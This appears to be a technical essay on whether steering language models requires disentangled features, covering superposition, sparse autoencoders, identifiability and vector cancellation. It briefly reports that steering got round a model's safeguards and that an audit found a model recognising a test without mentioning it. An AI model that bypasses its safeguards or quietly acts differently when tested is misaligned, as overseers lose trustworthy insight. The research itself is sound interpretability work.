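# Does reliable control of a language model's behaviour require disentangled features?

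## Features, steering and what reliable control requires

Developers usually control what a language model writes by wording the prompt or by training the model further, which alters its weights. Steering changes the numbers that the model computes while it generates text, and leaves the prompt and the weights alone. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and altered its demeanour, stated goals and biases. They could also use steering to get round the model's safeguards.

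A change meant to alter one behaviour of a language model often affects others too. For example, making a model's language more formal might also make it refuse fewer requests. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can prevent this without first separating the model's internal representations of formality and refusal. They disagree partly because they use the word "disentangled" to mean at least three different things.

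### Features as directions

For every token, each layer of a model computes a vector, in practice a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the activation, h. A concept is any property of text or behaviour that people can name, such as formality, refusal or past tense. A feature is the direction or pattern in activations by which the model represents a concept. Most work on steering assumes that features are directions and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them:

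h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis (some features are directions) from a strong form (all are), and finds much better support for the weak one. Steering a single concept requires only the weak form, but representing all of a model's features as directions requires something close to the strong form.

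A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than the few thousand that would fit this way. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. They gave a network five features to store in a layer of two dimensions. When all five features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together and so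 seldom interfere.

Superposition is this storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The smallest useful case has three features in two dimensions. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Call them formality, refusal and past tense:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −½. Suppose that later layers read each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with h and replacing negative results with zero, much as Elhage and colleagues' networks did. A formal text has the activation w₁. Its raw readings are 1 for formality and −½ for each of the other two features, and replacing the negatives with zero gives 1, 0 and 0. Although the three features overlap heavily, the layer reads each one correctly as long as they occur one at a time.

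### Adding a vector

The simplest form of steering adds a fixed vector v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. The usual way to get v is to collect examples with the concept and examples without it, and to subtract one average activation from the other:

v = (mean of h over examples with the concept) − (mean of h over examples without it)

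This is the difference-in-means vector. For *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods of control, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) computed one for each of 500 concepts, using 144 short examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. They scaled each vector to length one and chose the strength for each concept by trying fourteen values. Subtracting the means cancels whatever the two sets of examples have in common, but not other differences between them. If the formal examples happen to use the past tense more, v will contain some past tense.

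Even a perfectly clean vector can have side effects, as the triangle shows. The table gives the readings after the cut-off at zero, for v equal to the formality direction w₁ and α = 1.

| Text | Activation | Formality | Refusal | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal text | w₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal text, steered | w₁ + w₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | w₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal, steered | w₂ + w₁ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

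The vector works as intended on the formal text. On the refusal, it adds only half the intended formality and removes half the refusal. No other vector in the plane avoids this problem, because the three directions sum to zero. The three raw readings therefore also sum to zero, and any vector that raises one must lower the other two by the same total. A vector at right angles to w₂ would leave the refusal reading unchanged but lower the past-tense reading by as much as it raised the formality reading.

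The damage may be smaller in real models. Their layers have far more dimensions, so any two features overlap much less, although there are many more pairs. The damage also depends on how later layers read the activation. A method that finds the smallest set of directions adding up to w₁ + w₂ would recover formality and refusal at full strength. Such methods are known as compressed sensing, and Elhage and colleagues point out that they are in principle much more powerful than the single layer in their toy networks. Only experiments can show how well the later layers of a large language model recover features.

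### Setting a latent

A difference-in-means vector needs someone to name the concept and find examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a small network that learns, from unlabelled activations, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each of its units is a latent, with its own direction dᵢ. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes how strongly each latent is on,

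zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where uᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking zᵢ and stretching dᵢ, without changing the reconstruction. Other SAEs use variations of this method. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, in which a latent stays at zero until it reaches a learned threshold and the penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths.

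Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were on for an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That leaves up to about a third of the variance outside the dictionary. Replacing h by ĥ would throw this remainder away and change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept. Their clamping procedure therefore keeps it:

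1. Compute the reconstruction ĥ and the error ε = h − ĥ.
2. Set the chosen latent j to a fixed value c and leave all the others as they are.
3. Decode, add ε back unchanged, and pass the result to the next layer. Do this at every token.

Almost everything cancels, and what remains is

h′ = h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

So clamping a latent also adds a vector. The only difference from h + αv is that the strength depends on the latent's current activation. Clamping an inactive latent to c adds c times its direction, and clamping an active latent to zero subtracts its contribution.

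When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest value in the training data, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They generally had to push latents beyond their normal range to get interesting results, but at about a hundred times the maximum the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that related latents normally activate together, so clamping only one of them requires a more extreme value. If so, a single latent is a smaller part of the model's computation than one would expect from its label.

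The direction dⱼ is an ordinary vector in activation space. In general, nearly all its coordinates are nonzero, so it is as dense as a difference-in-means vector. The sparsity is in the list of latent strengths, where almost every entry is zero. Wu and colleagues steered with SAEs by adding dⱼ to the activation, as they did with difference-in-means vectors. The terms "dense steering" and "sparse steering" therefore describe the vector's source, which is activations or labelled examples for dense steering and an SAE's dictionary for sparse steering.

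An SAE therefore does not remove the overlap between features. Suppose an SAE has learned the triangle perfectly, with latents for w₁, w₂ and w₃. Clamping its formality latent to 1 on a refusal produces w₂ + w₁, the last row of the table, and halves the refusal.

### Three things called disentanglement

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, report that the field has no widely agreed definition of disentanglement. One of the most cited, from a 2013 paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, requires that a change in one dimension of a representation correspond to a change in only one property of the data. Other researchers require the reverse, that a change in one property change only one dimension. If ten latents all encode refusal and nothing else, they meet Bengio's condition but not the reverse one. Steering by clamping one of the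 ten may do little to refusal, since nine remain, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect anything else.

Another question for language models is what is supposed to be disentangled. It may be the model's own representation, which is disentangled if each unit or direction in the activations stands for one concept and does not overlap with the rest. Superposition rules this out, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be a major reason why disentanglement has proved difficult.

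The disentangled object may instead be a description of the representation, such as the one a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides. The model stays unchanged, and the description lists latents that each respond to one concept. Such a description can be neatly organised but wrong about the model. The training data may not determine a single correct dictionary of latents (the problem of identifiability). SAEs also have known faults. One concept may split among several latents, or a general latent may fail to fire where a more specific one has absorbed its role.

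Disentanglement may instead refer to the effects of interventions, so that changing one thing changes one behaviour. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) defines it causally, as a set of ingredients each of which can change without affecting the others. The definition allows two ingredients to occur together in the data because they share a cause, which matters because concepts in real text are rarely independent. Almudévar and Ortega use the example of fruit. Even in a perfect representation, the variable for a banana's shape carries information about colour, because most bananas are yellow. A latent for legal language will carry information about formality for the same reason. Control would fail if turning down the legal language also turned down the formality of everything else, not merely because the two are correlated.

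In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) test separately whether latents give a disentangled description and whether steering them has disentangled effects. They score latents on how well each tracks one concept, then steer those latents and measure the effects on all the concepts. The triangle already shows that, at least in principle, the first doesn't guarantee the second, since its perfect SAE is a fully disentangled description but steering with it has entangled effects.

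Disentanglement also comes in degrees. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) calls a learned representation completely disentangled when its coordinates match the true factors behind the data one to one. It is partially disentangled when some coordinates mix several factors but not every coordinate mixes them all. For example, a model could represent refusal separately from everything else but mix formality with past tense.

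### Four tests of reliable control

Control is reliable to the extent that an intervention passes four tests.

1. It changes the target behaviour, in the intended direction and by a useful amount.
2. It leaves other behaviour alone. This property is selectivity, and it covers general competence as well as other named concepts. For every steering method that Wu and colleagues compared, a larger strength meant answers that followed the user's instructions less well.
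3. Its effects are predictable, side effects included. Someone who knows what two interventions do separately should, for instance, be able to say what they will do together. Mueller and colleagues test whether the effects simply add up, and treat this as a separate matter from selectivity: two vectors can each disturb five concepts and still do so in a perfectly additive way.
4. It holds on new inputs, of kinds that nobody used to build or tune it.

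Predictability can partly make up for poor selectivity. The steered refusal in the table ended with ½ for formality and ½ for refusal. Someone who has measured those side effects can correct for them by adding 2w₁ + w₂ instead of w₁. The activation becomes 2w₁ + 2w₂ and the readings are 1, 1 and 0, which means full formality with the refusal intact, even though the features overlap as much as before. The corrected vector does no visible harm on formal text either. But adding it to a text in the past tense, with activation w₃, gives exactly w₁, so the past tense is lost. Checks on formal texts and refusals miss this problem because the correction pushes their raw reading for past tense far below zero, and the cut-off turns negative readings into 0.

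That calculation shows that steering can change its target without side effects even in a layer whose features overlap. It also shows that steering that works on the inputs checked may still fail elsewhere. Any test of selectivity covers only a finite list of behaviours and inputs. Mueller and colleagues accordingly say that the degree of independence and disentanglement limits how far people can trust steering in new contexts.

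The question is whether an intervention can pass all four tests without a disentangled representation, or at least a disentangled description, to work from. One well-tested intervention on an entangled model would refute the claim that control always requires disentangled features, but controlling many behaviours at once, or behaviours nobody thought to measure, might still require them.

Researchers take three main positions. The first is that reliable control requires disentangled features, because without a list of the features and a way to change each one alone, an intervention can always have side effects that nobody checked for. The second is that entangled features are good enough if people measure what an intervention does and constrain its unwanted effects. The third is that only concepts where a side effect would do serious harm need to be separated, and that building in the separation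 during training may be easier than recovering it afterwards.

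## The case that control requires disentangled features

People who hold that reliable control requires disentangled features argue that an intervention has a predictable effect only if it acts on the cause of that effect. Moving a barometer's needle to "fair" won't stop the rain, even if the needle has always matched the weather. They take the causes of a language model's behaviour to be its features. A vector along the direction for formality changes formality, but if half the direction for refusal is mixed in, the vector changes refusal too. Turning down the strength doesn't help, because it shrinks the wanted and unwanted changes in the same proportion.

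In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) define the requirement precisely. They draw on causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the variables that generated raw data. On their account, a text comes from a list of concept values (its language, its formality and so on), and the model turns the text into an activation. Steering a concept correctly means turning any text's activation into the one the text would have had if only that concept had been different, so a vector that mixes concepts cannot do it. For example, steering language should turn the activation of an English sentence into the activation of its French translation.

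Measuring a vector's side effects and correcting for them works only if the available texts can reveal which features the vector mixes. If every formal text in a collection is also a legal text, a vector for formality, a vector for legal language and any blend of the two fit the collection equally well, and all of them pass a check on further texts from the same source. Their effects differ on a wedding invitation, which is formal but not legal. Joshi and colleagues call this kind of failure structural. Unless the data single out one set of features, several incompatible accounts of the model fit the evidence equally well. Directions taken from one of those accounts may work on familiar inputs but fail on new ones.

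Researchers who study superposition make a similar demand for a different reason. Cammarata describes their reasoning, then rejects it, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. They argue that a network in superposition could have folded its features together in many almost equally good ways, so knowing that two features share a neuron (a single unit of a layer) tells us almost nothing about either. They conclude, in Cammarata's account, that researchers must separate the features before examining any part of the network, usually with the help of an SAE or a similar tool that approximates the untangled version.

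According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The appeal for control is that a full list of the components would include everything an intervention might disturb.

The superposition researchers worry that a model's features overlap, which would remain a problem even for someone who knew every feature's direction. The causal researchers question whether anyone can learn the right directions in the first place.

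### Whether data can settle the features

A method identifies the features if, given enough data, it is certain to recover the true ones, except possibly for their order and scale. Order does not affect control, since it makes no difference whether refusal is latent 3 or latent 7, and neither does scale, since the user chooses the strength of the intervention anyway. A weaker guarantee is identification up to a linear mixture, in which each learned feature is a fixed weighted sum of the true ones. Without identification, the learned features may be any function of the true ones, and may differ each time someone trains the method.

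The best-known negative result on learning disentangled features without labels comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that if data come from two or more independent factors, such as the content of an image and the position of the objects in it, then infinitely many other sets of factors have exactly the same distribution. These sets are completely entangled with the original, meaning that a change to any one original factor changes every factor in the other set.

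The simplest case is a rotation. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal (Gaussian) variables with mean zero and variance one, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Both new variables, u₁ and u₂, also have mean zero and variance one. They are jointly normal with zero covariance, so they are independent. A scatter plot of z₁ against z₂ is a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree turn. Any process that generates data from z₁ and z₂ therefore has an equivalent that starts from u₁ and u₂, rotates them back into z₁ and z₂, and continues as before. Both processes produce the same distribution of data, so a learner can't determine from any amount of data which pair is the true one. The choice still matters for interventions, because raising u₁ by 1 while holding u₂ fixed raises both z₁ and z₂ by about 0.71.

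A rotation is easier to detect when the variables are sparse. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are each zero 90% of the time, independently, and take varying values otherwise. Exactly one of them is active 18% of the time and both are active 1% of the time, so the average number of active variables is 0.2. Nearly all the nonzero points in a scatter plot lie on the two axes, forming a cross. The same rotation turns the cross into an X. Whenever either original variable is active, both new ones are, barring an exact cancellation, so the average number of active variables rises to 0.38. A learner that looks for the sparsest description would pick the original pair, which is the hope behind SAEs.

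Sparsity alone is not enough to identify the features, because the theorem also covers variables that are not normally distributed. Two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a scatter plot that fills a square. Rotating the square produces a diamond, so the rotation is visible in the plot. The rotation can be hidden if each variable is first transformed into a normal one, the pair is rotated, and each result is transformed back to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The plot is then the same square, but each new variable depends on both old ones. This transformation is nonlinear, and a learner can rule it out only by assuming that the features mix linearly. Classical independent component analysis makes that assumption, and can then recover independent sources from their mixture as long as they are not normally distributed. For language models, the corresponding assumption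 is the linear representation hypothesis.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods of the time, on images rather than language. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation, fifty random seeds and seven datasets with known factors. Each model compressed an image into ten numbers. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true labels, and no evidence that disentanglement let models learn later tasks from fewer examples.

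That finding disappointed researchers who had expected disentanglement to help with prediction, transfer between tasks and interventions. It weakens the argument about control less, because it concerned how quickly models learn. A classifier that receives a mixture of formality and refusal can learn weights that separate the two, but a steering vector that contains the mixture adds both to the activation.

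### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues try to supply the missing guarantee for language models. They assume that activations are linear in the concepts,

h = Ac

where c lists the strength of every concept and the columns of A are the feature directions. With more concepts than dimensions, many different lists c give the same h, so inverting A is impossible. They get round this by studying pairs of texts. If δc is the change in concepts between two texts, the difference between their activations is

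δh = A δc

and every concept on which the texts agree drops out. In one of their examples, a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic frame differ in three concepts and agree on two, the shape and the object. Nobody has to label the concepts that differ, and a pair may differ in several at once.

A sparse shift autoencoder is an SAE trained on these differences. Its encoder maps δh to a code, and its decoder reconstructs δh from that code. The decoder is a matrix whose columns will serve as steering vectors. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in the code below a limit β.

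Joshi and colleagues prove that without the limit, the method recovers the directions only up to a linear mixture, so the learned decoder is AL for some unknown invertible matrix L. Suppose that only formality and refusal change, and that each has its own axis, so A is the identity matrix. Let L have the rows (1, ½) and (½, 1). The learned steering vectors are the columns of AL, namely (1, ½) and (½, 1), so adding the first one moves refusal by half as much as formality. The reconstruction is perfect, so the problem doesn't show up in the training error. The entanglement comes entirely from the learned decoder, since the model's own features don't overlap in this example.

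The mixture is visible in the codes. The encoder applies the inverse of L, which has rows (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3), so it encodes a change of 1 in formality alone, (1, 0), as (4/3, −2/3). The decoder correctly recovers (1, 0) by adding 4/3 of the first vector to −2/3 of the second, but the change in one concept has altered two entries of the code.

Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in formality, a third only in refusal, and a third in both, by varying amounts. The number of changed concepts averages 4/3 per pair. The mixed code needs two entries for almost every pair, so a limit of β = 4/3 rules it out. Joshi and colleagues prove the general case with an argument from earlier work by Sébastien Lachapelle, a co-author. Under their assumptions, every mixture of concepts raises the average number of entries, and only reordering and rescaling leave it unchanged. Each column of the decoder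 is then the direction of a single concept.

The same example also supports the view that control doesn't require disentangled features. Adding 4/3 of the first learned vector and −2/3 of the second changes only formality, so someone who knows those weights can steer selectively with an entangled dictionary. Finding the weights, however, requires pairs of texts that differ only in formality, which is the supervision that Joshi and colleagues hope to avoid. Their theorem is therefore a strong argument that unsupervised control depends on disentanglement, but a much weaker one when someone can collect labelled examples of the few concepts they want to control.

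### What the guarantee assumes

A sparse shift autoencoder needs varied data. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together include a change in every other concept. The pairs need not isolate single concepts, since three concepts that change two at a time meet this condition. The data does not meet it if two concepts always change together. For example, if every formal text is also a legal text, a sparse shift autoencoder cannot separate the two concepts any better than other methods can, and the only remedy is to find some formal texts that are not legal texts.

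The amounts of change must also vary continuously. Suppose that formality and refusal are each either on or off, and that half of the pairs gain both, 30% gain only formality and 20% gain only refusal. Describing a pair with the true features takes 1.5 entries on average. If a vector that adds both formality and refusal replaces the refusal vector, pairs that gain both need one entry instead of two, and pairs that gain only refusal need two instead of one. The average falls to 1.2, so the sparsity constraint favours the entangled dictionary. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of possible changes breaks their assumption, yet several of their tests use binary contrasts such as English against French. The problem may be less severe because activations vary from word to word.

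Superposition can still cause problems because the guarantee also requires the directions of the concepts that change to be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the layer has dimensions. The triangle of formality, refusal and past tense fails this condition if all three concepts change, because their three directions lie in a plane. Choosing pairs in which only a limited set of concepts can change restores the guarantee. But Joshi and colleagues also suggest that people can make pairs by drawing two prompts at random from a dataset, and in a varied dataset the concepts that change across these pairs could well outnumber the layer's dimensions. Even when the guarantee holds, the correct vectors may overlap with other features, and steering with them can then have side effects, as it did in the triangle.

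The theorem also requires β to equal the true average number of changed concepts, which nobody knows for real text. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values of the entries instead of counting them, and choose the limit at which repeated training runs agree best.

### Results on language models

The main tests use the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, because the linearity assumption has its best theoretical support there. Joshi and colleagues matched each known concept with one latent to maximise the total correlation, then averaged the correlations. A score of 1 means that latents and concepts correspond perfectly, up to order and scale. The table compares their method with an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, and with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labels.

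| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs: English and French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word pairs: masculine and feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Word pairs: language, gender or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Word pairs: English with French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
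| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The largest gain is on the word pairs that mix French and German, which Joshi and colleagues designed to test correlated concepts. This gain is less secure than it looks, because on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, their method scored 0.71 on the same pairs and a public SAE scored 0.70, although SAEs they trained themselves scored only 0.52 to 0.55.

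On the four datasets of real text, the lead over Gemma Scope is mostly small. For refusal it is 0.01, with a reported uncertainty of 0.04. Linear probes score highest on all four, by a wide margin for sycophancy and refusal. Someone who wants to find refusal and has labelled examples would do better to train a linear probe on them.

At least three of the eight datasets (the first two and TruthfulQA) also contain only one changing concept. The matrix L is then a single number, so a linear mixture is just a rescaling and there is nothing to disentangle. High scores on them are therefore not evidence that sparsity removes mixtures.

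To test steering, Joshi and colleagues compared each learned vector with the difference in activations between held-out texts that differ in one concept. Methods with higher identifiability scores generally produced vectors closer to this difference, most clearly on the two sets of word pairs with more than one concept. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. This is the most direct support for the claim that identifiability helps control on new inputs, though moving from occupations to household objects is a small change.

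In one robustness check, Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more latents than there were changing concepts. Its identifiability score on the word pairs fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but its steering became more accurate. (These numbers are hard to reconcile with the scores of about 0.9 in the table, which also come from oversized autoencoders.) This counts against the view that disentanglement makes steering accurate, since losing so much of it should have made steering worse. They conclude that a higher score does not always bring better steering. However, the score may understate disentanglement because it matches only one latent to each concept. A concept split among several latents scores badly even if none of them affects anything else.

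Only one experiment involved generated text. Joshi and colleagues took the decoder column that correlated best with gender labels, added it while Gemma continued prompts about male-dominated professions, and counted gendered words. Female pronouns became dominant at a lower steering strength than with the Gemma Scope vector. They did not measure whether anything else changed. In the samples they print for one prompt, about an announcement by the CEO of a tech startup, the CEO resigns, retires or steps down in nine of the twelve steered continuations and in none of the three unsteered ones. This difference could be chance in so small a sample, or the vector could mix gender with something else. The model may also associate female CEOs with resignations, in which case even a pure gender vector would have this effect. Counting pronouns cannot distinguish between these explanations.

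### Whether anyone can decompose a whole model

A practical objection is that full decomposition may be out of reach. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Lindsey's other reasons have little to do with whether decomposition can succeed. More of the models' reasoning now happens without appearing in their text, so people need other ways to monitor it, and a growing number of incidents need investigating. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already described a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving safety problems directly.

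These decisions are good evidence that nobody should plan on having a complete list of features soon, but they do not refute the causal argument. If reliable control requires disentangled features and nobody can get them, nobody can have reliable control. To refute the argument, an opponent has to produce a case of reliable control without disentangled features.

Some newer tools work without decomposing activations into features, but they only read activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. A description may still be useful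 if it leaves out a feature, but a steering vector that contains an unnoticed feature changes that feature every time it is used.

Cammarata's essay raises the opposite objection, proposing as a working hypothesis that networks never needed untangling. It blames the apparent tangle on weak tools and fixable faults in older architectures. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of the units had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

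If they are right, the case for SAEs weakens, but the causal argument still holds. Its requirement for separate parts also becomes easier to meet, since the model's own neurons might supply them. A neuron with one main function may still be poorly suited to control. Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts, and that weak activations tend to occur on related subjects. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so turning it up could plausibly affect what the model writes about those.

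## The case that control can work with entangled features

Developers control language models every day without knowing their features. Someone who adds "keep it short" to a prompt doesn't know which directions in the activations will change, and someone who fine-tunes a model on polite replies usually doesn't either. They read what the model writes and adjust. People who think entangled features are good enough for control generalise from this practice. They argue that a controller has to know how each available intervention changes the output, but not what any internal unit means.

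An aeroplane's controls are entangled. Using the ailerons to roll into a turn also swings the nose the wrong way, so the pilot cancels the swing with the rudder. A pilot who knows how much swing comes with a given amount of roll can fly well despite the entanglement.

Defenders of this view can also answer the identifiability theorems, which mostly concern data that a learner only observes. Locatello and colleagues' two sets of factors produce identical data, so observation alone can't distinguish them. But a developer can add a vector, run the model and read the output as often as they like, and so learn whether the vector changes a behaviour or is only correlated with it. This requires someone to score the outputs for every behaviour the developer cares about.

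There is some evidence that knowing where a model stores information is less useful for control than one would expect. Researchers often check whether they have found where a model stores a fact by editing that location and seeing if the model's answers change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that this doesn't show the location is the best one to edit, and finds that edits can work better elsewhere in the network.

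Control engineers routinely use feedback to manage systems they only partly understand. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that popular steering methods correspond to the simplest kind of controller, whose correction is proportional to the current error. They add the two other standard terms, one for accumulated past error and one for how fast the error is changing, and report more reliable control across several families of models. However, their feedback signal is the steering vector, not a score of the finished text, so if the vector is a poor measure of the behaviour, the controller will correct the wrong thing.

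### Cancelling a side effect

Suppose a developer wants a model to be warmer but not more sycophantic (readier to agree with users regardless of the facts). In a simplified example, the model has a layer with two dimensions. Later layers compute warmth as the dot product of that layer's activation with (1, 0), and sycophancy as its dot product with (0.6, 0.8). These two directions are the readouts.

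Adding (1, 0) raises warmth by 1 and sycophancy by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) also raises warmth by 1, but it changes sycophancy by

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0

The readouts overlap as much as before. The only cost is that the new vector is 1.25 times as long.

The developer can find this vector without knowing the readouts. Suppose they have two steering vectors from two different sets of examples, (1, 1) and (1, −1). They add each one to the model's activations and score the resulting text. Both raise warmth by 1, but (1, 1) raises sycophancy by 1.4 and (1, −1) lowers it by 0.2. To get warmth alone, they need amounts a and b of the two vectors such that

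a + b = 1 and 1.4a − 0.2b = 0

The solution is a = ⅛ and b = ⅞, and the mixture is (1, −0.75) again.

| Vector added | Change in warmth | Change in sycophancy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −0.2 | 1.41 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The same method works for any number of behaviours. The developer measures how much each vector changes each behaviour, records the results in a matrix M, and solves Ma = t. Here a lists how much of each vector to use, and t lists the desired change in each behaviour, usually 1 for the target and 0 for the rest.

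### What cancellation needs

The developer must know the couplings, and a correction can change a behaviour that nobody measured, as it did with the past tense in the triangle. If later layers also read playfulness along (0, 1), the corrected vector lowers playfulness by 0.75, whereas (1, 0) does not change it.

The effects must also be roughly linear, so that doubling a vector doubles its effects and the effects of two vectors add up. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) builds a steering method on this assumption, but the linearity is only local. At small steering strengths, doubling the strength makes the error in a linear approximation about four times as large. Effects measured with gentle steering may therefore not hold at the extreme values that Templeton and colleagues needed.

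Finally, the two readouts must not be nearly parallel. If later layers read sycophancy along (0.98, 0.199), changing warmth without changing sycophancy takes the vector (1, −4.92), which is about 5 times as long as (1, 0). In general the length is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two readouts. The extra length magnifies errors. If the developer misjudges the direction of the sycophancy readout by 3 degrees, the vector of length 1.25 changes sycophancy by about 0.07, and the vector of length 5 changes it by about 0.26. The long vector also lowers the unmeasured playfulness by 4.9. If the readouts are exactly parallel, no vector added at that layer can change warmth without changing sycophancy.

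The measured overlaps between traits look manageable. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several traits at once, reports a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for a concise and an expert tone. Adding unit vectors therefore moves the activation by 1.46 along each direction in the first pair, instead of the intended 1, and by only 0.55 in the second. If readouts overlapped by the same amounts, cancelling the side effects would make a vector only about 12% longer.

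But these cosines measure overlap between steering vectors, and the readouts may overlap by different amounts. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if the two coordinates are warmth and sycophancy, steering with either vector changes both. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) transforms the activation space so that the steering directions for different attributes become orthogonal, then steers each attribute by changing one coordinate. Steering one attribute may still affect others, depending on how later layers use the result, so side effects can only be checked in the model's outputs.

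### Whether a steering vector is unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many other vectors would work just as well as the one a developer finds by trial and measurement, so no one can identify a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour.

Their argument concerns the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. Let o₀ be the logits without steering. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. For weak steering, the logits are approximately

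o ≈ o₀ + αJv

The null space of J consists of the vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v has no effect on the logits, because

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If the null space contains a nonzero vector, it also contains every multiple of that vector, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that when a vector makes text more formal, this doesn't show that the model represents formality along that vector. That follows from the proposition. Their further conclusion, that reliable interventions need more than behavioural testing, doesn't follow, because if two vectors produce the same logits, it makes no difference to a developer which one they use.

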